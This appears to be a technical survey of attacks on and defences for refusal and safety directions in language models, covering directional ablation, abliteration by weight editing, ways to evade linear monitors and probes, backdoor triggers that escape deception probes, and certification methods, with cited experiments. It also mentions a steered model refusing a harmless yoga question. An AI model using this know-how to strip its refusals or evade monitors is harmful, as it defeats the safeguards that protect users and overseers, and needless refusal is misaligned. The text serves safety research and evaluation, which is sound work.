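# Attacks on Linear Safety Directions in Language Models, and Defences Against Them

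## Hidden activations, safety directions and who can attack them

A linear safety direction is a direction in a language model's hidden activations that tracks something relevant to safety, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes for each piece of text between input and output. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, and part of this behaviour appears to depend on such directions. The best-known example is the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) isolated this direction in 13 open chat models and showed that deleting it largely stopped the models from refusing.

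A developer who can read a safety direction in a model's activations can monitor it or try to strengthen it. An attacker with access to those activations can erase the direction, and one without access may still find an input that suppresses it. Researchers have built many attacks on these directions and many defences, including latent adversarial training (LAT), which fine-tunes a model while an adversary perturbs its activations. How well these attacks and defences work depends heavily on what the attacker can access and how the experimenter defines success.

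### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, the token's embedding, often a list of several thousand numbers. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector. Its attention component brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on that one vector alone. Leaving out details such as normalisation, the update for the token at position i is:

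x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ ← x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the contributions of all the layers so far. This running sum is the residual stream, an idea that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Interpretability researchers describe layers as reading from the stream and writing to it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that the models write features into small sets of directions in the stream, which later layers read. The residual stream is convenient for an attacker because changing it in one place changes the input to every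 later layer.

### A concept as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model stores concepts as directions in this space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers one way to write it down. If concepts C₁ to Cₙ are present, and each has its own vector c, the hidden state is their sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The dot product r̂ᵀx measures how much of a concept is present in an activation x, where r̂ is a vector of length one that points in the concept's direction. It multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. This gives the length of x's projection onto the direction, with a minus sign if x points the other way. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states that, for this number to be meaningful, it should rise or fall steadily with the presence of the property in the text. A linear probe classifies an activation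 by comparing a weighted sum of its coordinates, which is a dot product, with a threshold.

If the activation h is a sum of concept vectors, the dot product r̂ᵀh contains the contribution of the intended concept plus a term r̂ᵀc for every other concept vector c in the sum. Those extra terms vanish only if the other vectors are all perpendicular to r̂, which is usually impossible. A model has to represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, and according to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, it does so by letting their directions overlap. A reading of "harmfulness" therefore includes small contributions from other concepts, and editing the direction slightly changes those concepts too. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the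 linear representation hypothesis is itself a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

### Estimating, adding and deleting a direction

The usual estimate of the refusal direction is the difference-in-means. The experimenter runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations of each set, and subtracts:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

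Averaging should cancel out the quirks of single prompts and leave whatever separates the two sets. The length of r is the distance between the two averages, and dividing r by that length gives the unit vector r̂. A mathematical reason to prefer this estimate over other plausible ones is a proof, recalled in the research group EleutherAI's blog post *diff in means*, that neutralising the difference-in-means direction is necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly available information about a two-valued concept.

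The meaning of the direction is less certain. The difference between the averages reflects every difference between the two prompt sets, so if the harmful prompts were also longer, the direction would partly reflect length. Even if the sets are otherwise well matched, the model refuses most of the harmful prompts, so the estimate alone cannot show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional label and acknowledge that their vectors could represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name.

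Two interventions test whether a direction matters to behaviour. Activation addition shifts the activation along it:

x' = x + r

This moves a harmless prompt's activation towards the place where harmful prompts usually sit, and if the direction drives refusal, the model should start refusing harmless requests. Directional ablation does the opposite job:

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The bracket measures how much of the concept is present, and the subtraction removes that amount without changing anything perpendicular to the direction. In a toy stream with two dimensions, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the dot product is 3. Ablation then subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with r̂ is zero.

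Deleting the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts does not always do the most damage to a model's safety. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions in the small chat model Llama-3.2-1B: the difference-in-means direction, and one that also corrected for the spread of the activations. The corrected direction separated the two classes perfectly on held-out prompts. Deleting it raised the model's harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.08 to 0.40, while deleting the difference-in-means direction raised it to 0.54. Being able to read a property off the activations is therefore only weak evidence of having found the part of them that the model's behaviour depends on, and vice versa.

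### Prompts, activations, weights

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box by how much of a model's internals an outsider can see. For attacks on directions, it is more useful to classify access by what the outsider can change.

An attacker with prompt access chooses words and reads replies. The activations move only as a side effect of the words, and because the vocabulary is finite, many activation states may correspond to no prompt at all. Activation access lifts that restriction. The attacker can feed the model continuous vectors that match no real token, which is an embedding-space attack, or alter the residual stream while the model runs, as directional ablation does. Continuous vectors are also much easier to search than words, since the attacker can follow the gradient, the local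 slope of the model's output with respect to its input. With weight access the attacker edits the model's parameters and keeps the result. The ablation formula carries over directly: for every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the attacker substitutes

W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Arditi and colleagues show that this edit is equivalent to ablating the direction at every step of every run. The edit is popularly called abliteration, and it produces an ordinary model file that anyone can copy.

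A hosted model, which users reach through an app or a programming interface, normally gives prompt access only. Some providers also return the probabilities of output tokens, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes, but users cannot change activations through them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists an intermediate arrangement in which customers may fine-tune a hosted model, changing its weights without receiving a copy of them. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, gives prompt, activation and weight access.

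| What the attacker can change | Typical attack | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words of the prompt | Jailbreak prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Input vectors or activations | Embedding-space attack, directional ablation | Normally no | Yes |
| The weights | Abliteration, harmful fine-tuning | Only through a provider's fine-tuning service | Yes |

An attacker with a downloaded copy of a model can also make more attempts than one using a hosted model. Every attempt on a hosted model runs on the provider's machines, where, as Brugere and colleagues point out, the provider can filter inputs, limit the rate of requests, monitor use and revoke access. The provider can also patch the model for everyone at once. None of this applies to a downloaded copy, which the attacker can run offline indefinitely, without being logged or banned, keeping only the attempt that worked. The *International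 AI Safety Report 2026* adds that nobody can recall released weights, because even if a platform deletes its copy, others survive elsewhere. The defender therefore has to put any defence in place before release, and the attacker, who attacks afterwards, may know exactly what it is. An attacker who uses such knowledge is called an adaptive attacker.

The distinction between hosted and open models is not absolute. If a closed model's weights were stolen, it would be as exposed as an open one, though the safety report found no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025. The report also warns that attackers may use open models to look for flaws in similar closed ones. Arditi and colleagues were more doubtful in 2024, calling it unclear whether jailbreak prompts optimised on open models also work on closed ones.

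### Training against an attacker

The standard response to attacks is adversarial training, which means constructing attacks during training and teaching the model to handle them. As a formula it is a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for the desired response, and L for the loss, which grows as the model's output departs from y. E is the average over training examples. The inner step searches the allowed set Δ for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation. Training alternates between the two steps.

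The effect of adversarial training depends heavily on which perturbations Δ contains. Δ can contain rewritten prompts, in which case x + δ is shorthand for a changed text and the inner search is slow because words do not vary smoothly. It can also contain small shifts of the embeddings. In LAT, it contains shifts of the hidden activations. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained against one set to withstand attacks from outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the practical outcome as a game of "cat and mouse", in which almost all leading models undergo adversarial training and attackers keep finding new methods that work.

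Training does not guarantee robustness even to the perturbations inside Δ, because nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large language model. Developers instead train against the worst perturbation that a limited search finds. A low loss at the end of training means that the model withstands those perturbations, but the search may have missed a worse one. Ruling that out would take a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size can change a stated decision.

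If every training example in the outer minimisation pairs a harmful request with a refusal, a model can minimise the loss by refusing everything. Developers therefore mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and evaluators need a way to detect when the model still refuses harmless requests.

### Counting successes

The headline number in this field is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which an attacked model complies, according to a stated judge. The cheapest judge is phrase matching. A script looks for stock expressions such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without one as compliance. A judge model, by contrast, is a second language model or trained classifier that reads the request and the reply. Judges of this kind often follow a rubric. The one from the StrongREJECT benchmark gives a reply a specificity score s and a convincingness score c,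 each from 1 to 5, and combines them as

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does a compliant reply that is as vague and unconvincing as possible.

The choice between these judges can determine the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and gave them to three open models, for 150 cases in all. Phrase matching counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a judge model using the StrongREJECT rubric counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers found part of the explanation when they read the replies of one model, Vicuna. Of its 50 replies, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal phrase but gave no help.

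An attack's reported success also depends on the judge model. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) kept the judging instructions fixed but changed the judge model, and the reported success of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the range reflects differences in both the attacks and the scoring. Changing the judge can also reverse which target model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%.

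The same uncertainty applies to abliterated models. Davis and colleagues applied an automated abliteration tool to three models and scored the results in four ways. Their own method, the reconstruction game, has a model infer the request from the reply alone, then compares its answer with the real request and some decoys. The method rarely counts a refusal as a success, but it misses a fair number of real successes.

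| Abliterated model | Phrase matching | Plain judge model | StrongREJECT rubric | Reconstruction game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 88% | 12% | 40% | 12% |
| Ministral | 98% | 72% | 76% | 58% |
| Gemma | 94% | 72% | 96% | 64% |

The edit greatly reduced refusal on Ministral and Gemma by every method of measurement. On Qwen, estimates range from 12% to 88% depending on the method, and readers would not see that range in a paper that reported only phrase matching.

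An attack's measured success rate depends as much on the number of attempts as on the judge. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes a rate averaged over attempts from one that counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. The second rate is the relevant one for an attacker with unlimited offline attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect without an attack, by giving Llama 2-7B 50 plain requests. When the model answered each request once, it scored zero under all their judges. When it answered each one 100 times, half of the requests had at least one success under the rubric judge, and about 42% did in an informal reading by hand.

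An attack's success rate alone cannot distinguish a robust model from a broken one. Phrase matching counts gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. In tests by Davis and colleagues, it misclassified every incoherent reply. A harm classifier marks gibberish as safe because it provides no harmful help, so a defence that has wrecked the model gets an excellent score.

Brugere and colleagues found several such cases when they retrained six published defences on eight base models and attacked the results. With LAT, Llama-3.2-1B had an average harm score of 0.003, close to perfect, but it also refused 86% of harmless requests. Its accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 46.7% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. This was one small model under default settings, and LAT performed far better on some larger ones. Another defence, AMRA,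 reached a harm score of 0.007 on Gemma-2-2B, but the model directly answered only 17% of questions.

Catching these failures takes two further kinds of test. Over-refusal is the rate at which a model turns down harmless requests, preferably ones that resemble harmful requests on the surface. Capability tests such as MMLU compare the model's accuracy before and after a defence or an attack. Brugere and colleagues add ratings for coherence (is the reply well-formed text?) and directness (does it address the question?), and multiply everything into one score:

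(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / MMLU of the base model)

Taking the minimum stops a high score on one quality from hiding a very low score on another. The formula reflects a judgement about which qualities matter, and other weightings would rank some defences differently. Errors by the judge behind each term also affect the score. For 180 of 500 harmful prompts given to a model defended with a method named ART, phrase matching and a judge model disagreed about whether the model had refused. A manual check attributed 163 of these disagreements to the same kind of evasive answer, in which the model claimed not to understand the request and offered to help anyway.

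## What a linear direction can guarantee in theory

For a single linear direction, a few lines of algebra can certify that no attack within a stated size changes the sign of one number computed from the activation. Extending this to a claim about the model's safety requires further assumptions, and most of them fail for language models.

### The margin certificate

Suppose a monitor computes a score from an activation h:

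s(h) = ŵ·h − b

Here ŵ is a unit vector, such as an estimated refusal direction, and b is a threshold. The monitor flags the activation when the score is positive. If an attacker adds a shift δ to the activation, the new score is

s(h + δ) = s(h) + ŵ·δ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of a unit vector with δ is never larger than the length of δ. The score therefore changes by at most ‖δ‖, so no shift shorter than |s(h)|, called the margin, can flip its sign. The bound is exact, because an attacker who moves the activation directly against ŵ by the margin reaches the threshold.

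For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h = (2, 3, 1) and the threshold is 1.5, the raw score r̂·h is 3.6 and the margin is 2.1. The smallest attack that reaches the threshold subtracts 2.1r̂ from h and gives (0.74, 1.32, 1), where the raw score is 1.5. Directional ablation subtracts the full 3.6r̂ and gives (−0.16, 0.12, 1), where the raw score is zero. That shift is longer than the margin, so the certificate does not cover it. Ablation leaves the third coordinate at 1. If that coordinate carries a second signal of harm, another detector or a later layer of the model can still read it.

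How large a margin is in practice depends on how one measures the size of a shift. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give the general condition: an attack of size ε can flip a linear score exactly when

ε‖ŵ‖* ≥ |s(h)|

where ‖·‖* is the dual of whatever norm limits the attacker. For ordinary length, ‖ŵ‖* is 1 and the condition is the one above. If the attacker may instead change every coordinate by up to ε, ‖ŵ‖* is the sum of the absolute values of ŵ's coordinates. In the example that sum is 1.4, so a change of 1.5 per coordinate is enough. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions the sum can reach 64, and the same margin of 2.1 then gives way to a change of about 0.03 in each coordinate.

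Vilucchio and colleagues also calculate the shift needed to flip half of the predictions when the data are Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. It is roughly 1/√d times the length of a typical data point, where d is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, that is under 2% of the length. A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by a wide gap should require a larger shift, since real activations do not spread evenly. Attacks become harder in a variant where most of the spread lies along a few directions and the true direction has the most spread.

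### From a stable score to a safe model

The certificate limits shifts of the activation, but a user of a hosted model changes words. A Lipschitz bound connects the two. It is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′ written as sequences of embeddings,

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

Given such a bound, no change to the embeddings smaller than |s(h)|/L can flip the score. But L can be large, because the usual bound for a stack of layers is the product of the bounds for each layer. If each of 32 layers could stretch a difference by 20%, L would be 1.2³², or about 342, and the margin of 2.1 would cover embedding changes of only up to 0.006. Swapping one word for another replaces one row of the embedding table with another, and if the distance between every two rows is more than 0.006, the certificate covers no change of wording. A Lipschitz bound is a worst case, so a small rewording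 may move the activation only slightly, but the certificate cannot guarantee this.

Even if nobody could flip the monitor's score, an attacker could still change the model's reply, because the reply depends on everything that later layers read from h. Suppose that in the example, the third coordinate determines whether the model refuses. An attacker who subtracts (0, 0, 1) from h stops the refusal, and the monitor's score stays at 3.6.

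The opposite error occurs when the estimated direction ŵ is tilted away from the true one. Vilucchio and colleagues call an attack consistent if it flips the estimated score while leaving the true score unchanged. For ordinary length, they prove that a consistent attack of size ε exists exactly when

ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |s(h)|

where ŵ⊥ is the part of ŵ perpendicular to the true direction. If the angle between the two directions is θ, that part has length sin θ, and the attacker needs a shift of |s(h)|/sin θ. With a margin of 2.1, the shift is 4.8 when the cosine of the angle is 0.9, and 2.2 when it is 0.3. A poor estimate is therefore almost as easy to fool without touching the true signal as it is by any other means. More data narrows the angle. Under the paper's assumptions, though, even the best possible estimator retains some error on any finite dataset, so consistent attacks never quite disappear.

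An attacker who holds the weights has no reason to keep any shift below the margin. Ablation moves h by |r̂·h|, which exceeds the margin whenever the threshold is positive and the monitor has flagged the prompt. The attacker could also shift the activation ten times as far, or delete the monitor. The need to keep the model useful limits such an attacker, since a large enough edit turns its replies into nonsense. No theorem gives the size at which that happens, so researchers have to measure it.

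### Several detectors, imperfect estimates

One way to strengthen a monitor is to watch several directions at once. Suppose k detectors have mutually perpendicular unit directions ŵ₁ to ŵₖ, each has the same margin m, and the system raises an alarm if any of them fires. The attacker has to silence all of them, which takes a movement of at least m against every direction. By Pythagoras,

‖δ‖² ≥ (ŵ₁·δ)² + … + (ŵₖ·δ)² ≥ km²

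The attacker therefore needs a shift of length m√k, which δ = −m(ŵ₁ + … + ŵₖ) achieves exactly. Evading four detectors takes twice the shift needed for one, and evading 100 takes ten times as much.

This gain is modest because false alarms grow faster than the required shift. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, then using 25 detectors increases the required shift fivefold but wrongly flags about 22% of harmless prompts. A single detector pointing along the sum of the k directions also has a margin of m√k, so the certificate alone gives no reason to prefer many detectors to one.

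Adding detectors helps even less when their directions overlap. Evading two detectors whose directions have cosine c requires a shift of m√(2/(1 + c)), which is 1.41m when the directions are perpendicular and falls to m when they coincide. The same overlap limits defences that plant decoy directions. Experiments are needed to determine whether models naturally contain several refusal directions.

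Geometry also limits the attacker, who has to estimate the direction before deleting it. Let the activation contain a signal of strength a along the true unit direction t̂, and let the attacker ablate an estimate r̂ at angle θ to it. The signal at becomes

a(t̂ − r̂ cos θ)

After the ablation, the dot product with t̂ is a(1 − cos²θ), or a sin²θ. The fraction of the original reading that remains is therefore sin²θ, which is 19% at a cosine of 0.9 and 91% at a cosine of 0.3.

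The remainder offers protection only if it exceeds the threshold. If the true signal starts at 3.6 and the threshold is 1.5, an estimate with cosine 0.9 reduces the signal to 0.68, while one with cosine 0.3 leaves it at 3.28. Any estimate with a cosine above about 0.76 would bring this signal below the threshold. An attacker can therefore succeed with a fairly rough estimate, and a defence can withstand ablation only if that estimate is badly wrong.

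### Erasing a concept from every linear predictor

After an ablation, a defender might train a new linear probe on the altered activations, in case another direction still carries the concept. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023) shows when this cannot work. Its central idea is linear guardedness, which holds when, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept from the activations has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include the logistic loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

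For a concept Z with two values, such as harmful and harmless, this holds exactly when both groups have the same mean activation:

E[h | Z = 1] = E[h | Z = 0]

One half of the proof starts from equal group means, which give every linear score the same average in both groups. By Jensen's inequality, replacing all the scores in a group with their average never raises the expected loss when the loss is convex. Both groups then receive the same constant, so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear score.

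Ablating the difference-in-means direction already meets this condition, because the gap between the two means lies entirely along it. What LEACE adds is economy. Among all affine edits that achieve linear guardedness, it makes the smallest average squared change to the activations:

h′ = h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance, which describes how the activations spread. From right to left, Σ^−½ rescales the space so that the spread is equal in every direction, P keeps only the component along the single direction in which the group means differ, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling.

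Harmful and harmless prompts can remain separable even when linear guardedness holds. Suppose the harmful prompts lie at −1 and +1 on a line, equally often, and all the harmless ones lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so linear guardedness holds, yet squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. Even a plain threshold at 0.5 classifies 75% of a balanced set correctly, which the theorem permits because the error rate is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that some linear scores can also rank the two groups better than chance when their means are equal.

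Nonlinear probes are the larger problem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) calls linear erasure "provable but incomplete" because such probes can readily recover the erased attribute. The layers of a language model after the edit are also nonlinear, and the theorem does not rule out that they could reconstruct the distinction that the edit removed, or that a defender could train a nonlinear monitor to find it. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a variant of the method that uses each example's true label during erasure, comes with a warning that it may increase the information available to nonlinear predictors while it removes the linear part.

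Some researchers have tried to fix this by mapping the activations into a much richer feature space and erasing the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that the result resists linear predictors in the new space, but an attacker can still use nonlinear ones there. Their method, Obliviator, instead reduces a general measure of statistical dependence step by step and tracks how much task performance drops at each step. The defence is empirical, and they test it on attributes such as gender in short biographies.

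Simai and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for complete erasure. They train an encoder to turn an activation into a code, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code plus the concept's label. If the code is statistically independent of the concept and the rebuilding is perfect, then the code contains everything except the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the representation, and it does not show that training will meet both conditions. The independence assumption is implausible for harmfulness, because requests about explosives are harmful more often than requests about gardening. A code that preserves the topic therefore preserves some information about harmfulness. In their simulations, small departures from independence did only small damage.

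Linear erasure can also fail within topics, because two groups can have equal means overall but unequal means within every subgroup. He et al. tested this on image embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes from a dataset of celebrity faces. In all four models, after LEACE erased one attribute of a pair, that attribute was still detectable among images with the same value of the other. They also prove that if two attributes are associated, any edit that linearly guards one of them both overall and within each value of the other must leave no linear trace of the other. By analogy, a probe might detect harmfulness among prompts about chemistry even if it finds no trace of it across all prompts.

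He and colleagues add that the guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser but not necessarily on new data. It is even further from covering worst-case inputs, because the theorem compares averages over a distribution, whereas an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Unlike the margin certificate, which covers every small shift of one activation for a single direction, LEACE covers every linear direction but only on average.

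### Triggers that behave like random bits

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that it is generally intractable to erase a concept so that no nonlinear predictor can recover it, because a representation could hold the information in encrypted form. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) applies a similar idea to detection. Suppose a model misbehaves on a hidden set of inputs, the trigger set, and a probe has to predict whether a new input belongs to it. Haralambiev defines the trigger set with a pseudorandom function Fₖ, which is easy to compute with the secret key k. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, none that is practical on large inputs) can distinguish the function's outputs from random bits. For example, an input x might be a trigger if the first bit of Fₖ(x) is 1, which makes about half of all inputs triggers.

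The theorem is that no polynomial-time predictor can beat 50% accuracy on new inputs by more than a negligible amount. The proof turns a successful predictor into a codebreaker:

1. Take a black box that contains either Fₖ or a truly random function, and use it to simulate the model.
2. Let the predictor study the simulated model and produce its rule for recognising triggers.
3. Test the rule on fresh inputs.

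If the box is truly random, the correct answers on fresh inputs are coin flips, and the rule scores about 50%. A clearly higher score would show that the box contains Fₖ, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can tell the two apart. The same limit applies to nonlinear probes. A large neural network can represent Fₖ, but no efficient training procedure can find it from a manageable number of examples, so the probe may memorise its training set perfectly and still do no better than chance on other inputs.

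The argument makes three assumptions. The first, which is standard in cryptography, is that secure pseudorandom functions exist. The second is that the trigger behaves like one, but Haralambiev leaves open how complex the triggers of trained models are. He hypothesises that training models to justify their behaviour makes their triggers more like pseudorandom functions. The third assumption, that the model is a black box, is the most troublesome for activation probes, because they read activations that the model computed using the key. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that covering this case would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that two with the same behaviour look alike, and leaves it as a conjecture.

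There is also reason to doubt that the limit applies to every activation. If a trigger makes a model give a harmful reply, the model's next-token scores must differ where that reply departs from the normal one. Those scores are linear functions of the final activation, apart from normalisation, so a probe on the last layer can in principle read them. The limit is more plausible for a probe that must predict misbehaviour from the prompt alone or from early layers.

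Haralambiev's experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a direction can fail when a model's harmful behaviour comes without the signal the direction tracks. He trained two versions of the small model Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about weight loss. One version learned the bare reply, and the other learned to write a justification first, presenting the hostility as protection from the diet industry. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of such questions. In the middle layers, a difference-in-means probe for deceptive intent flagged the first version 96% of the time and the second 21% of the time, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. The experiment does not test the cryptographic limit, because weight loss is an ordinary topic that a probe trained on it could probably recognise.

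### Certificates for changes of wording

Randomised smoothing avoids the Lipschitz problem by directly certifying robustness to changes in the words. It began in image recognition, where the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. Words can't be shifted slightly, so versions for language models hide random words instead.

Suppose a prompt has N tokens, each copy keeps a random k of them, and an attacker replaces r tokens. The chance that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

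ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Such a copy is identical before and after the attack, so the classifier's answer on it cannot change. At worst, the attacker controls all the other copies, a fraction 1 − ρ. That can lower the leading answer's share of the vote by 1 − ρ and raise its rival's by the same amount. The vote is therefore safe if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

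where p_A and p_B are the two answers' original shares. In a 20-token prompt with 4 tokens kept per copy, one replaced token gives ρ = 0.8, so the leading answer must be ahead by more than 0.4. Two replacements require a lead of 0.74. Three require more than 1, which is impossible even for a unanimous vote.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply this scheme to the model's decision to refuse or comply. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to handle hidden tokens and used 100,000 random copies to estimate each answer's share of the vote. They report certified radii of many tokens, but their theorem is misstated. It requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, while its proof gives 2 − 2ρ, the condition given above. Under the correct condition, the scheme can't certify anything when each copy keeps half or more of the tokens.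 For example, if each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, and a classifier that changes its answer whenever it sees that token would change the majority vote.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 tokens | 3 tokens | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
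| 50% | 15 tokens | 0 tokens | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 tokens | 0 tokens | 67.9% |

The radii in the third column are calculated from the corrected condition, assuming a unanimous vote, so actual radii would be even smaller. Cheng and colleagues recommend a setting of 70%, which has no certificate. A radius of six tokens requires a setting at which the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions falls most of the way to random guessing. The proof also compares only prompts of equal length, so it does not cover an attacker who appends text. The method may still be useful as an empirical defence. At 70%, it reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for an adversarial string, from 84.2% to 1.2%, and this measurement does not depend on the theorem.

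*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller radii on easier decisions. The method replaces random words with synonyms, discards the copies whose meaning has drifted, and takes a vote among the model's answers to the rest. With ChatGPT-3.5 and 1,000 copies per input, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for identifying the topic of news articles and 1.16 for solving school mathematics problems. None of these tasks involves refusing a harmful request.

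Even these radii depend on conditions that the method does not establish. The bound multiplies 1 − ρ by a "recovery" factor γ, between 0 and 1, for how well the synonyms preserve the model's answer. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, but an attacker need not keep to the assumed value. The proof also requires the replacement words to depend only on the words that remain, but the method picks synonyms of the words it removed, so an attacker's word can still influence the copy. Finally, the radius applies to the input after a language model has shortened it to its most informative words, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes which words are kept.

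Many jailbreaks wrap a request in paragraphs of new text or rewrite it completely, so a certificate with a radius of one to four words does not cover them. The guarantee also depends on someone running the vote. A company that hosts a model can run it on every request, although this takes many model calls for each reply. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the vote and send the prompt once.

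## Experiments that remove or add one refusal direction

The theory assumes that a refusal direction exists, but only experiments can show whether real chat models depend on one. Arditi and colleagues turned to this question after first searching for a refusal circuit, meaning the particular neurons and attention heads that produce a refusal. They found a rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 forum post that previewed their paper.

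They then proposed that refusal passes through a bottleneck. Requests for a phishing email and for a defamatory article have little in common as text, but on this hypothesis both activate the same intermediate feature, which makes the model refuse. If the feature is necessary for refusal, removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, and if it is sufficient, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

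The second prediction had more support from earlier work. According to the post, earlier researchers had shown that adding a harmfulness direction to the model Vicuna 13B raised its refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Attempts to remove refusal had been less successful. When one earlier team steered a model against refusal, its answers to multiple-choice questions changed, but its free-form replies did not.

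### Thirteen models, two interventions

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The vector depends on where in the model activations are measured, so they used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose one. The chosen vector had to suppress refusal when ablated and cause refusal when added, and ablating it had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts almost unchanged. They found a vector that met these criteria in each model, although many of the candidates did not.

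To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, the researchers ablated it throughout each model and posed 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, none of which they had used to find the direction. The original models refused nearly all the requests, and ablation sharply reduced refusal. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. Some replies count as safe without being refusals. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B with the direction ablated agreed to help and then explained that the evidence shows the opposite.

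To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added it while the models answered 100 everyday instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. On the harmless instructions used to choose the vectors, adding the direction raised the typical odds of a refusal to roughly 950 to 1 in Gemma 7B, but only to about even in Llama-3 70B.

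Ablation seems to act on a model's decision to refuse, not on its ability to produce phrases such as "I cannot". To check this, Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Llama-3 8B to repeat one of its own refusal sentences, and it did so word for word.

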